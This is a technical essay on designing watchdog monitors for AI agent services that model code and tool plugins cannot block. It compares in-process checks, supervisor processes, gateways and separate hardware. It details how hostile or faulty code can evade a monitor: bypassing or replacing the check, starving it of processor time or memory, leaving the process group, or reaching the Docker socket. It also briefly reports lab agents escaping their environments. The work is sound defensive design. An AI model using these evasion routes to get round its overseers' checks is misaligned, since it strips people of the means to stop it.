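# Independent watchdogs for AI systems: safety monitors that model code and tool plugins cannot block

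## What a watchdog is and what it means to block one

In computing, a watchdog is a monitor that acts by itself when the system it watches stops responding or breaks a rule. The simplest form is the watchdog timer, which engineers build into machines that have to run without an operator at hand, such as space probes and motor controllers. Services built on language models need something similar, because the program that calls the model, runs its tools and passes the answer to the user can hang, or go wrong while still running at full speed. A monitor meant to catch either failure is useless if the failing program can block it, whether by accident or on purpose. Blocking a monitor means keeping it from running, from seeing what happens or from acting. Most of the design problem is deciding where the monitor sits and what it shares with the code it watches.

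### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a counter that starts at some number N and drops by one at every tick of a clock. The watched program has to write the starting value back before the counter reaches zero, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the clock ticks f times a second, the program has T = N/f seconds between kicks, so a counter that starts at 5,000 on a clock of 1,000 ticks a second allows five seconds. A healthy program kicks well within that time, and the timer does nothing. A program that is stuck in an endless loop, or waiting for a reply that never comes, stops kicking. When the counter reaches zero, the timer restarts the computer, or first puts the machine into a safe state, for instance by switching off motors and heaters so they cause no injury while the fault lasts.

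If the program kicks the timer every p seconds and then hangs, the timer fires between T − p and T seconds after the hang.

The timer detects a failure by the absence of a kick, so it works even if the failed program cannot respond or report the fault correctly. However, a kick proves only that the instruction that sends it still runs. On a Linux machine, a small background program can kick the timer at regular intervals without testing anything, and the timer then guards against little more than a crash of the whole operating system. Careful designers make the kick depend on tests of memory, temperature or the activity of other programs. Some timers also treat a kick that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a tight loop around the kick. Software uses the same idea in the heartbeat, a regular signal that a component sends to show that it is still making progress.

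A timer does not check what the program does between kicks, so an AI service also needs a monitor that checks content or actions. This monitor reads text before it reaches the user, or a model's command before it runs, and allows or refuses it. It can detect a dangerous instruction in a fluent answer, which a timer cannot. But it checks only what reaches it, so it returns no result if it has stopped or if the code that should pass it the text has stopped. A watchdog for an AI service therefore has to detect these stoppages as well as check content or actions.

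### A chat service and three faults

One example is a chat service that answers questions using web search. Its evaluation loop is the code that repeatedly calls the model, runs its tools, checks the output and passes it on. When a user sends a question, the loop forwards it to the model, which outputs a search request. The loop runs the search plugin, a piece of added code that often comes from a third party, and calls the model again with the results. The model then generates its answer at 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. The loop checks the text and writes it to the stream, the open connection that delivers the answer to the user piece by piece.

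All of this happens inside a process, which is a running program plus the memory and connections the operating system has assigned to it. Processes ordinarily cannot write to each other's memory. A process may contain several threads, which are separate lines of execution that take turns on the processor or run at the same time. Threads share everything the process has, including the connection to the user and the memory that holds the monitor's data.

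In the silent hang, the search plugin requests a page from a website that never replies, and nobody has set a time limit. If one thread runs every step in sequence, no later model call, check or write happens. The user sees half a sentence, and the stream stays open because the process still exists and has not closed it. The operating system does not treat a lack of output as the end of the stream. A monitor on the same thread has also stopped, so if the plugin had begun to move files or place an order, nothing would be left to interrupt it.

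The unchecked stream, by contrast, looks healthy from outside. Checks take time, so many builders would run them on a separate thread to avoid delaying the text. Suppose the check sends each passage to a second model for a verdict, and that model's server stops answering. The checking thread waits, but the sending thread carries on at 50 tokens a second. If the sending thread also resets the watchdog timer, the timer will never run out. The amount of unchecked text that gets through depends on the stop latency, which is the time from the fault or violation until nothing more reaches the user. A stop latency of L seconds lets through 50 × L unchecked tokens, so ten seconds lets through 500 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words of English.

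A service fails open if it keeps running without checks when its monitor is unavailable, and fails closed if it stops. The builder of the chat service could make it fail closed by holding back each passage until the monitor's verdict arrives. But if no verdict comes, the text stops while the connection stays open, and something still has to detect the hang and end it.

The remaining fault is hostile code, which may be in the plugin or in model code, meaning code that the model writes or chooses and the system then runs. If it runs in the same process as the evaluation loop, it can use the loop's connections to write directly to the stream, bypassing the check, or replace the check with a function that approves everything. It can also keep resetting the timer while the loop hangs, or use up memory until the monitor crashes. Code can also disable a monitor by accident, as when a cleanup command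 ends every process with a certain name and the monitor has that name.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor has been computer security's standard answer to hostile code for half a century. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A panel studied the problem, and Anderson (1972) set out its conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Anderson argued that existing systems, designed for a benign environment, could contain accidents but could not withstand a user with legitimate access who wrote programs to defeat the controls. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the person running it may do.

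Anderson placed three requirements on the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker could change its decisions. It must always be invoked, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough to analyze and test in a way that someone can assure is complete, because otherwise there is no reason to believe it works in every case. The requirement that it always be invoked also applies to the operating system, as Anderson made explicit in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972).

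GCOS III, a commercial system of the time that ran on the HIS 635 computer, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. The mechanism was therefore not always invoked. If the operating system is itself counted as the mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse, and Anderson took the success of several penetration exercises as enough evidence that it protected itself poorly.

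The requirements apply well to the chat service. A check that is always invoked rules out the unchecked stream, because every path from the model to the user goes through it. If the check is also tamper-proof, the hostile plugin can neither write past it nor replace it. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* describes the three requirements as the necessary and sufficient properties of any system that claims to enforce access controls securely.

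Anderson's three requirements may be enough for access control, but a watchdog needs more. Suppose the builder of the chat service meets all three. The check sits in memory that no other code can write to, every token has to pass through it, and someone has proved its 200 lines correct. The plugin then enters an endless loop at a priority that leaves no processor time for anything else. The monitor never runs again, but it still meets the requirements because nobody has altered it, the proof still holds, and no token gets past the check, since no tokens are moving.

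The gap lies in the meaning of "always invoked", which requires a check at every access but does not require the mechanism to run at any particular time, or at all when no program makes a request. A reference monitor refuses requests, whereas a watchdog has to act when requests stop coming, and sometimes has to end an action it allowed a minute earlier. Anderson lists denial of service to legitimate users among the aims of an outside attacker, but none of the three requirements addresses it, and Irvine calls availability as a security objective "subjective". This omission was reasonable in a study of military secrets, because a frozen computer discloses nothing, but a chat service that freezes with its connection open, and perhaps with a plugin still running, remains a problem.

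### Independent progress

Traditionally, each flight function on an aircraft, such as the autopilot or flight management, had its own computer system, so a fault in one could not easily spread to the others. Sharing a computer saves weight, power and money, but Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, points out that one faulty function might then monopolise the processor or the communication lines and deny service to all the others, which can do almost nothing to stop it.

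Rushby proposes a "gold standard" for shared systems: they should keep faults from spreading as well as an idealised system in which every function has its own processor, its own peripheral devices and dedicated lines to the others. This requires both spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning keeps software in one compartment from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. He reports that the Phobos I spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Temporal partitioning guarantees that software in one compartment cannot affect the service another gets from a shared resource, including how promptly, how often and for how long it gets access. Spatial partitioning is close to tamper-proofing, but none of the 1972 requirements corresponds to temporal partitioning, which the perfect monitor in the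 frozen chat service lacked.

Applied to a watchdog, the idea yields a fourth requirement, independent progress: whatever the watched code does, the monitor continues to run, to learn what is happening and to be able to stop the service. Put as a bound, there must be a number of seconds B such that the stop latency never exceeds B for any behaviour of the watched code. In the chat service, that also caps the harmful text that can reach the user after a violation, at 50 × B tokens. To keep such a promise the monitor needs five things of its own:

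- Processor time that the watched code cannot use up, or an endless loop in the plugin starves the monitor.
- Memory that the watched code can neither overwrite nor exhaust. A monitor that has to request more memory in the middle of an emergency may not get it.
- A clock. If the watched code can stop or reset the clock, no time limit ever expires.
- A view of events that does not depend on the watched code's reports. In the unchecked stream, a monitor that counts tokens on the connection notices text without verdicts, while one that waits for the loop to call it notices nothing.
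- A means of stopping that works without the loop's cooperation. Setting a flag that the loop should read at its next step achieves nothing if there is no next step.

The monitor must be protected from the loop, but not the other way around, because the monitor's purpose is to interfere with the loop.

A monitor cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive something from the code it watches. Rushby faces the same difficulty, since his standard of "unaffected by other software" works for functions that never communicate but needs qualification for those that do. In practice, the monitor may read from the loop but must never wait for it without a time limit. Rushby's standard also addresses faulty code and relies on healthy components to look after themselves, while security work assumes that every component is untrustworthy. He suggests that strict temporal partitioning should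 exclude denial of service altogether, but leaves the formal proof to others.

A weaker guarantee may be enough. Millen (1993) described a "denial-of-service protection base", a resource monitor that supports a limit on how long well-behaved processes wait. Rushby considers such schemes probably unacceptable for strictly partitioned systems, because one program can still slow another down even if it cannot shut it out. A watchdog can tolerate some slowing if the limit is firm, because the longest possible wait becomes part of B.

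Designers can look for these five resources in four places:

- The monitor can run inside the agent's own process, as a function or thread beside the evaluation loop.
- It can run in a separate process on the same machine, as a supervisor that starts the agent, limits it and can end it.
- It can run at a gateway, a separate server through which all traffic between the user and the AI system passes and which holds the user's connection.
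- It can run on separate hardware, with its own processor and clock and with control over the watched machine's power or network link.

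## Putting the monitor inside the agent's own process

The easiest place to put a monitor is the agent's own process, because the software that runs the agent usually supports adding one. Many developers take their evaluation loop from an agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI, which lets them register functions that run before or after each step. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents an open-source set of checks that developers can add this way. A check in this position can observe a great deal, adds almost no delay and is easy to set up. But it shares threads, a language interpreter and memory with the code it monitors, so an ordinary bug in a plugin can stop it.

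### What an inner check can see

In the simplest case, a developer wraps a tool with two lines of code, as in Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*. Each call to the tool then goes first to a policy engine, which checks the action and its arguments against a file of rules. If a rule forbids the action, such as deleting a database table, the engine raises an error and the tool never runs. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build the same separation into a complete runtime, the program that runs an agent. The model only proposes actions, and the host application authorises them, prompting the user where necessary. They contribute an architecture and claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

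Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute for such a check. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% in an internal test that relied on instructions alone, using 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts. That result supports a check in code, but the code could run in any of the four places.

Running inside the agent's own process gives a monitor more context. Suppose the search plugin in the chat service reads a file of customer names and sends them to an outside website in an ordinary web request. If the rules permit that website, a network filter can detect only an encrypted connection to a permitted address. A check inside the process can read the file name and the contents of the request, and can track the order of the two steps. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an interceptor with seven detectors for sequences like this one, in which each step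 looks harmless by itself. The interceptor also undoes several kinds of disguise in shell commands before it applies its rules.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's whole plan before the first tool runs. Each step lists the tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, its estimated cost and whether its effects are reversible. NEXUS applies nine rules to the plan, scans the arguments for credentials and sensitive file paths, and computes a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. A monitor outside the agent's process could do this only if the agent exported its plans.

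Some inner checks don't use this view. Microsoft's toolkit judges each action separately. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that may read a database and send Slack messages, and so can post the customer list to a public channel without breaking a rule.

Results are good on the developers' own tests and weaker elsewhere. AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios. It reached 96.7% on another 630, but Yang ran that test with patched rules and does not present it as a test on unseen cases, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. NEXUS reached an F1 score of 0.949 on 128 synthetic plans. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe plans caught, and 1 is perfect. On AgentHarm, a public collection of agent tasks, NEXUS scored only 0.591, because harmful and harmless tasks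 there often use the same tools and differ mainly in intent.

NEXUS also picked the right one of its four responses for 64% of the synthetic plans, against 37% for rules alone. This comparison needs caution because some of the cases used to choose the thresholds may also be in the test set. Hossain and colleagues report 300 training, 63 validation and 128 test cases, a total of 491, but the benchmark has only 428. The F1 score is less affected by this problem because it did not change with the thresholds.

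### Speed and repair

The chat service generates a token every 20 milliseconds, so nobody would notice a check that takes a fraction of a millisecond. Microsoft reports that evaluating its rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 0.205 milliseconds per plan, and Yang reports a few milliseconds for AgentTrust without its optional call to a second model. Microsoft adds that its figure is the full overhead only for a single agent in a single process. When agents exchange messages over a network, signatures and transmission raise the overhead to 5–50 milliseconds per interaction.

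*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) advertises "no sidecars, no proxies", meaning no helper program beside each copy of the agent and no extra server in the path of its traffic. For a small team, this may matter more than latency, because the team has nothing else to install, pay for or keep running.

An inner check can also repair an action instead of ending the session. AgentTrust has 37 rules that suggest a safer alternative. If a command would let every user of the machine change a file, AgentTrust proposes one that lets only the owner change it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) compared repair with stopping the agent. Its monitor learns from past runs how likely an agent is to stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the model again cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and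 kept 80.4% of the baseline task completion. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Repair therefore left about five times as much unsafe behaviour as halting did, so it suits actions whose consequences the user can accept or reverse.

All these figures measure how long a check takes after it has started. NEXUS takes 0.205 milliseconds once it starts, but a watchdog also needs a limit on how long it may wait to start.

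### A timeout that never fires

Python services often handle many users in a single thread with an event loop, which keeps a list of tasks and timers. The loop runs one task until it has to wait for something, at a point the programmer marks with `await`, and then picks the next. Each conversation's evaluation loop is one such task. Nothing else in the thread can run until the current task reaches an `await` and actually waits there, so the design depends on every task doing so soon.

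Checks inside the agent's process commonly run in the same event loop as the agent. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives sample code for Microsoft's toolkit in which the agent's own code awaits the policy engine's decision. Suppose the chat service runs its model calls, search plugin, policy checks and a one-second timeout in one event loop.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The policy engine approves the search. The evaluation loop sets a timer for 1,000 ms and starts the plugin. |
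| 5 ms | The plugin requests a web page and awaits the reply. The event loop is free and serves other users. |
| 300 ms | The page arrives. The plugin starts to rank its passages, and a bug makes the computation endless. The ranking code contains no `await`. |
| 1,000 ms | The timer is due. The event loop compares the clock with its list of timers only between tasks, and the plugin has not given up its turn. |
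| 10,000 ms | The timeout has still not run. Every other conversation in this event loop has also stopped, and so have their policy checks. |

The stop latency in this example has no upper limit, even though the timeout is correct and the policy engine is as fast as advertised. If the website had not replied at 5 milliseconds, the timer would have fired on time, because the plugin would still have been waiting at an `await`. A builder who tests the timeout only with an unresponsive website would therefore see it pass. JavaScript services on Node.js, another common platform for agents, also run on an event loop and can freeze in the same way.

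Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists "expensive loops, or runaway agents" under denial of service, and its defences include a kill switch and execution limits. PyPI's *Agent OS* page, which documents the toolkit's policy engine, describes signals named after those in Unix, including SIGKILL. Unix carries out a SIGKILL whatever the program is doing. Agent OS is Python code running in the same process as its agents, so its version can run only when it gets a turn, like any other code in that process.

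Safe defaults do not help either. AgentTrust refers an action to a human if the interceptor raises an error or cannot reach its second model, and Yang wrote 13 tests to check that it does. But an endless computation raises no error, and the code that would detect the missing verdict may be in the same blocked thread.

Even a timer that fires can only request a stop. To cancel a task, Python's event loop raises a special error inside it, at the `await` where the task is waiting. The error normally passes up through the task's code and ends it, but the task can catch it. A plugin that retries after every kind of error may treat the cancellation as another failed attempt and continue. A plugin may also catch the error to close its files or log out of a server, and this cleanup can hang as well. Python's usual function for time limits, `wait_for`, waits until the cancelled task has ended, so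 a call with a one-second limit can take a minute.

Cancellation works this way because the threads in a process share memory and locks. If a monitor could stop a thread at any instant, the thread might leave a record half changed or a lock unreleased, and the rest of the process would continue with the damage. Jin and colleagues accordingly list "cancellation where supported" among Agentao's answers to irreversible actions.

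### What a monitor thread can rescue

An obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own thread with its own timer. In standard Python, whether this works depends on the global interpreter lock, which a thread must hold to execute Python code. When another thread is waiting for the lock, the interpreter signals the holder to release it after 5 milliseconds by default, and the holder does so between two instructions of its code.

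If the ranking code in the timeline is ordinary Python, the monitor thread therefore still runs and can detect that the event loop has stopped, even though the timeout inside the event loop fails. The same is true if a plugin makes a blocking network call on the event loop's thread, because Python's standard library releases the lock while it waits for a reply.

The monitor then has to stop something, which is harder. Python has no safe way to end one thread from another. Another thread would normally close an event loop's connection by queuing a request on the loop, but here the loop has hung. The monitor can instead shut the connection down directly through the operating system, which protects the user but leaves the plugin running. Or it can end the whole process, which also ends every other conversation in it.

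Native extensions can stop an ordinary monitor thread from running. These are pieces of compiled code, often in C or Rust, that Python programs call for heavy work. The interpreter cannot take the lock back while compiled code runs. The extension has to release it, and its author may not have written it to do so. Python's own regular expression engine, which programs use to search text for patterns, holds the lock for an entire search, and a badly written pattern can take hours on some texts. If a plugin runs such a search, the monitor thread and all the others wait until it ends. The monitor's own searches can cause the same problem. AgentTrust, for example, looks for signs of risk with 42 regular expressions, and its maintainers have to make sure that no unusual command can make one of them run that long.

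Python includes one watchdog that works even when an extension holds the lock. Its `faulthandler` module can start a compiled thread that waits for a set time and then, unless the program has reset it, records what every thread was doing and ends the process. But this thread cannot run Python code, so it cannot evaluate a policy or end just one of many conversations.

There is also a version of Python without the lock, which developers call free-threaded Python. It appeared as an experiment in Python 3.13 in October 2024. Python 3.14, a year later, made it an officially supported option, but the standard build of 3.14 still has the lock. In the free-threaded build, a monitor thread can run while an extension computes. Two limits remain:

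- If a program loads an extension whose author has not marked it as compatible, Python by default turns the lock back on for the whole process. A single old plugin can therefore bring the problem back.
- Python's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, has to pause every thread that is working with Python objects. If an extension computes for a long time without reaching a point where it can pause, the collector waits for it, and the other threads, including the monitor, wait too.

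Free-threaded Python therefore reduces the number of cases in which a monitor thread fails, but gives no firm limit on its stop latency.

The remaining faults, such as an exhausted thread pool, do not depend on the interpreter lock. To keep slow plugins off the event loop, a builder can run them in a fixed pool of worker threads. Python's default pool for event loops has four more threads than the machine has processor cores, up to 32. On a four-core machine, eight searches that never return occupy every thread. The event loop and its timers still run, but cancelling a search only ends the wait for its result and leaves the worker stuck. If the monitor's check is the ninth job, it never starts. A monitor with its own thread avoids the queue as long as it needs nothing from the pool. A dependency on the pool is easy to miss, because the event loop also uses it by default to look up internet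 addresses, and a check that contacts a second model may need such a lookup.

In a deadlock, two threads each wait for something that the other holds. Suppose the plugin's thread locks the conversation record to add a search result, and waits for the monitor's verdict before unlocking it. The monitor has to read the record to reach a verdict, so it waits for the lock, and neither thread can continue. Running the monitor in a separate thread doesn't prevent this, because that thread is one of the two that are stuck. The monitor can recover only if it sets a time limit whenever it waits for a lock, and can act without the information that the lock protects.

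When memory runs out, Linux may kill the process, which also ends the monitor. The user's connection then normally closes, which at least stops the stream. The worse outcome is that a request for memory fails inside the process and Python raises an error in whichever thread made it. If that is the monitor's thread and its code does not handle the error, the thread ends but the rest of the process continues, so the stream again goes unchecked.

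All of these are accidents. Code in the same process can also alter the monitor on purpose.

### An audit of one agent runtime

An inner monitor also depends on the quality of the runtime around it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. The runtime builds prompts, reads the model's replies, loads plugins and checks permissions. Each stage has the full privileges of the user who started the agent, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them.

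The team collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of security flaws) that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. That left 446, of which 146 were rated high or critical. The largest group was 77 flaws that allowed authorisation checks to be bypassed. Another 31 let a path lead to files outside the permitted folder, and 30 let an attacker inject commands.

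Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic tools could have found these flaws in the source code. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write rules for two such tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, and kept the later 217 for the test. With their standard rules, Semgrep found 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. The rates somewhat overstate how well the tools did, because a flaw counted as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed.

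The rules also produce many false alarms. On the current OpenClaw code, which has 16,433 files, the two tools raised 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The team checked 25 warnings from each tool by hand, and 6 of the 50 were real. A builder who wants to clear a runtime of such flaws before trusting a monitor inside it would have to sort through thousands of warnings.

The audit covers a single project, and the number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws in it. It also mostly leaves out the faults in the timeline. The team excluded denial of service because reading source code cannot show how a program behaves under load. They kept only 17 cases of resource exhaustion in which the code visibly lacked a safeguard, such as a limit on input size. So the audit is evidence that the code around an inner monitor has many security flaws and nothing to contain them, but it does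 not show how often that code hangs.

### One layer among several

Defenders of inner checks reply that nobody should use one alone. Microsoft's launch post states that "no security layer is a silver bullet", and its list of limitations places the toolkit between filters for the model's text and an outer layer of containers and network rules. A container is an environment in which the operating system confines a program. Yang's threat model assumes that the interceptor is "in-process and trusted", excludes attackers who already control the runtime, and treats operating-system isolation as a complementary layer. PyPI's page for Agent OS also advises running agents in containers for true isolation, and mosiddi describes how to run the policy engine in its own container beside the agent.

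This is a fair defence of using inner checks to judge actions. An inner check can distinguish a sensible database query from a destructive one, which a container cannot do. Users can also tolerate an inner check that occasionally fails if something else guarantees that the service will stop.

But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the guarantee has to come from elsewhere. Adding more checks to the same process does not provide it, because one hang can stop them all. In Siddique's example, one agent has an audit log, a policy engine, a list of permitted tools and a detector for rogue behaviour, all in the same process. They look for different kinds of bad action, but one endless computation in the event loop stops all four.

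The outer layer in Microsoft's list still needs a watchdog of its own. Its containers, network rules and access controls are there to catch escape attempts, but a container can confine a hung agent indefinitely without shutting it down.

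## Putting the monitor in a separate process on the same machine

In the chat service, the supervisor would be a separate program that starts the agent and has its own memory and timer. An endless computation in the search plugin would then no longer stop the code that enforces the time limit. The two programs still share a processor, physical memory, disks and a kernel (the central part of the operating system, which controls the hardware). The agent can block the supervisor through any of these unless the builder prevents it.

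### Authority below the agent

The main argument for a supervisor is that developers build agent software to be changed. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an August 2026 essay by NVIDIA's AI safety and security teams, divides an agent into layers. The harness consists of the evaluation loop and its tools, context and session. Below it, a runtime controls what the agent can do. Some harnesses let developers replace almost any part, and in DeepSeek Harness even core behaviours are plugins. A safety check in such a harness can be replaced too, so NVIDIA concludes that the harness cannot reliably enforce limits on its own modification. Checks in the harness also rely on assumptions about how models behave, and these become outdated as models improve.

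NVIDIA's rule for dividing the work is "Above proposes; below decides". The harness may use the policy when planning, but the layers below it grant or refuse each request on the assumption that anything above them may be mistaken, compromised or hostile. A warning sign such as an anomaly score may reduce the agent's permissions but never extend them.

This affects the order in which programs start. If the builder of the chat service offers the policy check as a tool, the model can take a risky step without calling it. NVIDIA considers a control ineffective if the agent can decline to invoke it, so it creates the runtime first and then starts the harness inside it, along with the harness's plugins and any code the model writes. The same reasoning applies to a watchdog. If the evaluation loop launches its own watchdog, a plugin that hangs while the loop is loading leaves the service without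 one. Having the supervisor launch the loop ensures that the loop is monitored whenever it runs.

The essay cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 about agents that went beyond their intended boundaries. Some found an unexpected path from a lab environment to the open internet. These cases are good evidence against trusting the agent but weaker evidence for trusting the layers below it, since the lab environments had gaps too. NVIDIA concedes that its preferred controls can fail if someone writes a wrong policy. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it offers a runtime of this kind together with NVIDIA Sentry and its BlueField-4 hardware.

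### What the operating system supplies

The kernel gives each process its own memory. The processor looks up every address a program uses in a table that the kernel maintains, and the agent's table normally has no entry for the supervisor's private memory. A deadlock or an exhausted thread pool in the agent therefore does not spread to the supervisor. Debugging tools are an exception because they can read and change another process through calls such as `ptrace`, but Linux normally allows this only between processes with the same user identity.

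An ordinary Linux process can kill only processes that run under the same user account, so the supervisor needs its own account. If it shares one with the agent, a plugin can kill it with a single command. The builder can also give the agent a private process table, known as a PID namespace. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, an administrator's shell inside such a namespace tries to kill process 4242 on the host and gets an error saying that no such process exists.

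Scheduling no longer depends on the agent's cooperation either. A hardware timer interrupts the running program every few milliseconds, and the kernel can then give the processor to another process. This preemptive scheduling works even on a program that never reaches an `await`.

Finally, the kernel can end a process in a way that the process cannot block. It sends processes short notifications called signals, which a program can usually ignore or handle with a function of its own. The Linux manual page *signal(7)* states that no program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends a process, or SIGSTOP, which suspends it.

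A process can ignore SIGTERM, the usual request to shut down, or handle it with its own code. In Python, that handler may also be delayed, because the interpreter only notes that the signal has arrived and runs the handler later, in the main thread. If that thread is running an hours-long regular expression search, the handler waits until the search ends. SIGKILL avoids these problems because it runs no code in the target process.

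If a separate supervisor process runs the one-second timeout that never fired in the earlier timeline, the timeout fires at 1,000 milliseconds and the kernel normally ends the agent a few milliseconds later. The endless computation began at 300 milliseconds, so the stop latency is about 0.7 seconds.

When the monitor kills a process, every conversation in it ends without a chance to save its files, so a builder who wants to end one conversation at a time has to run each in its own process.

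### Ending a whole tree of processes

An agent usually consists of several processes. The search plugin may start a browser, which starts helper processes. If the supervisor kills only the process it launched, the others keep running. One of them may hold a copy of the user's connection, which stays open until every process with a copy closes it or exits.

A supervisor can send a signal to a whole process group, but a child process can leave its group with one system call, as background services routinely do. If the child's parent then exits, the kernel gives the child a new parent, and a supervisor that follows the links from parent to child loses track of it. Killing processes one by one from a list can also miss any that start after the supervisor has read the list.

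Control groups solve this problem. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's authoritative documentation, describes them as a mechanism for organising processes hierarchically. A new process begins in its parent's control group and stays there even if it detaches from its parent. It can leave only if it has permission to write to the files that define the groups, so the supervisor must withhold that permission. Stopping the agent then takes four steps:

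1. Before launch, the supervisor creates a control group, sets its limits and starts the agent inside it.
2. If the supervisor needs to suspend the agent, for example so that someone can examine it, it writes a 1 to the group's `cgroup.freeze` file. The kernel then suspends every process in the group and its subgroups until the supervisor writes a 0.
3. To end the agent, the supervisor writes a 1 to `cgroup.kill`, a file that Linux has had since version 5.14. The kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that are just starting.
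4. The supervisor waits, with a time limit, until the kernel reports that the group has no live processes left.

Freezing is not enough to protect a user, because a frozen process keeps its connections open.

The agent can still escape if it gets another program to start a process for it, because that process would belong to the other program's control group. Docker, a common program for running containers, takes such requests through a file called a socket. NVIDIA documents that its management server needs access to this socket when it runs in a container and creates Docker containers for agents. The agent must never have the same access, or it could start containers that its supervisor does not control.

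### Reserving resources for the watchdog

Restricting what an agent can access does not limit how much of the machine's resources it can use. For example, the old Unix mechanism `chroot` confines a process to one folder tree but does not restrict its privileges, system calls or processor time, according to lecture notes from Rutgers.

Suppose a plugin starts 1,000 busy threads on a machine with four processor cores, and the watchdog has one thread. If the kernel divides the time equally among threads, the watchdog gets 4/1,001 of a core, or about 0.4%. A check that needs 10 milliseconds of processor time would take about 2.5 seconds, and the chat service would deliver another 125 tokens in that time at 50 tokens a second. If the plugin and the watchdog are in separate control groups of equal weight, the kernel divides time between the groups first, however many threads each contains. The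 watchdog can then get at least half a core, and its check takes about 20 milliseconds.

The builder can also set hard limits. The UT Austin slides limit a program that grades student work to 1 GiB of memory, one processor core and 128 processes. The process limit stops a fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself until the machine can start nothing else.

The agent needs a memory limit, and the watchdog needs reserved memory. When an agent exceeds the limit of its own control group, the kernel looks for a process to kill within that group. Without a limit, the agent can use up the whole machine's memory, and the kernel's out-of-memory killer, which frees memory by ending processes, may kill the watchdog. An administrator can exempt the watchdog by setting its `oom_score_adj` to −1000. Child processes inherit this value, so if the watchdog launches the agent without resetting the value,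 the agent is exempt too.

Even if the watchdog survives a memory shortage, it may respond late, because the kernel may have moved its data to disk or discarded program code that can be read back later. The watchdog would then have to wait for a busy disk before it could stop the agent. The builder can prevent this by locking the watchdog's memory in RAM and having it allocate everything it needs at startup.

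The watchdog can also stall while sending messages to the agent. Suppose it sends ten 100-byte verdicts a second through a pipe, a one-way channel between two processes. A Linux pipe normally holds 65,536 bytes, so if the agent hangs and stops reading, the pipe fills in about 65 seconds. The watchdog's next write then waits for the agent to make room. To avoid this, the watchdog should use writes that return immediately when the pipe is full. It should also limit the length of each message it accepts from the agent, because a message without an end could fill its memory.

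Logging is harder because entries should not be lost. An agent can fill a shared disk or generate events faster than the watchdog can write them. A separate thread with a fixed-size queue keeps logging from delaying the timer, but the queue can still overflow. If the watchdog then discards entries, a hostile plugin can generate enough events to keep one of its actions out of the log, and if the watchdog waits for space, the plugin has blocked it. Stopping the agent when the queue fills is safer, although it causes some unnecessary stops.

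### When a killed process does not end

SIGKILL can take effect late. When a process waits for a disk or a network file server, the kernel may put it into an uninterruptible wait, because killing the process halfway through a transfer could corrupt data. The kill signal then stays pending until the wait ends. Newer kernel code often uses waits that a kill signal can end, but some drivers still don't. If the disk has failed, the wait may last until someone restarts the machine.

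A process whose only thread is stuck in this way runs none of its own code, so it can't send another token or delete another file. If it has several threads, the kernel ends those that aren't stuck. But the stuck thread keeps the process's connections open, including the one to the user, so the user may still see half a sentence even though the supervisor did everything correctly.

The supervisor may also enter an uninterruptible wait if it writes its log to the failing disk, so the thread that does the stopping should never touch a disk. If the control group still contains a live process a second or two after the kill signal, the supervisor has to use another method, such as having the user's connection closed elsewhere or restarting the machine. A kill signal alone therefore cannot guarantee the bound B on stop latency.

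### OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents. *Securing AI Agents On Linux*, in Open Source For You, points out that it combines the kernel's existing isolation mechanisms and adds no new ones. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that also contains its child processes and the code it generates. Each sandbox has a supervisor that checks requests to the outside. A management server creates the sandboxes and distributes their policies. NVIDIA calls this server a gateway, although it does not have to carry the traffic between a chat service and its users.

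NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier version in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. In that version, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, Docker applied the processor and memory limits to the sandbox container. Because the supervisor shared that container, an agent that used up the allowance could starve it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* now places the supervisor outside the agent's workload, which is a real improvement for a watchdog.

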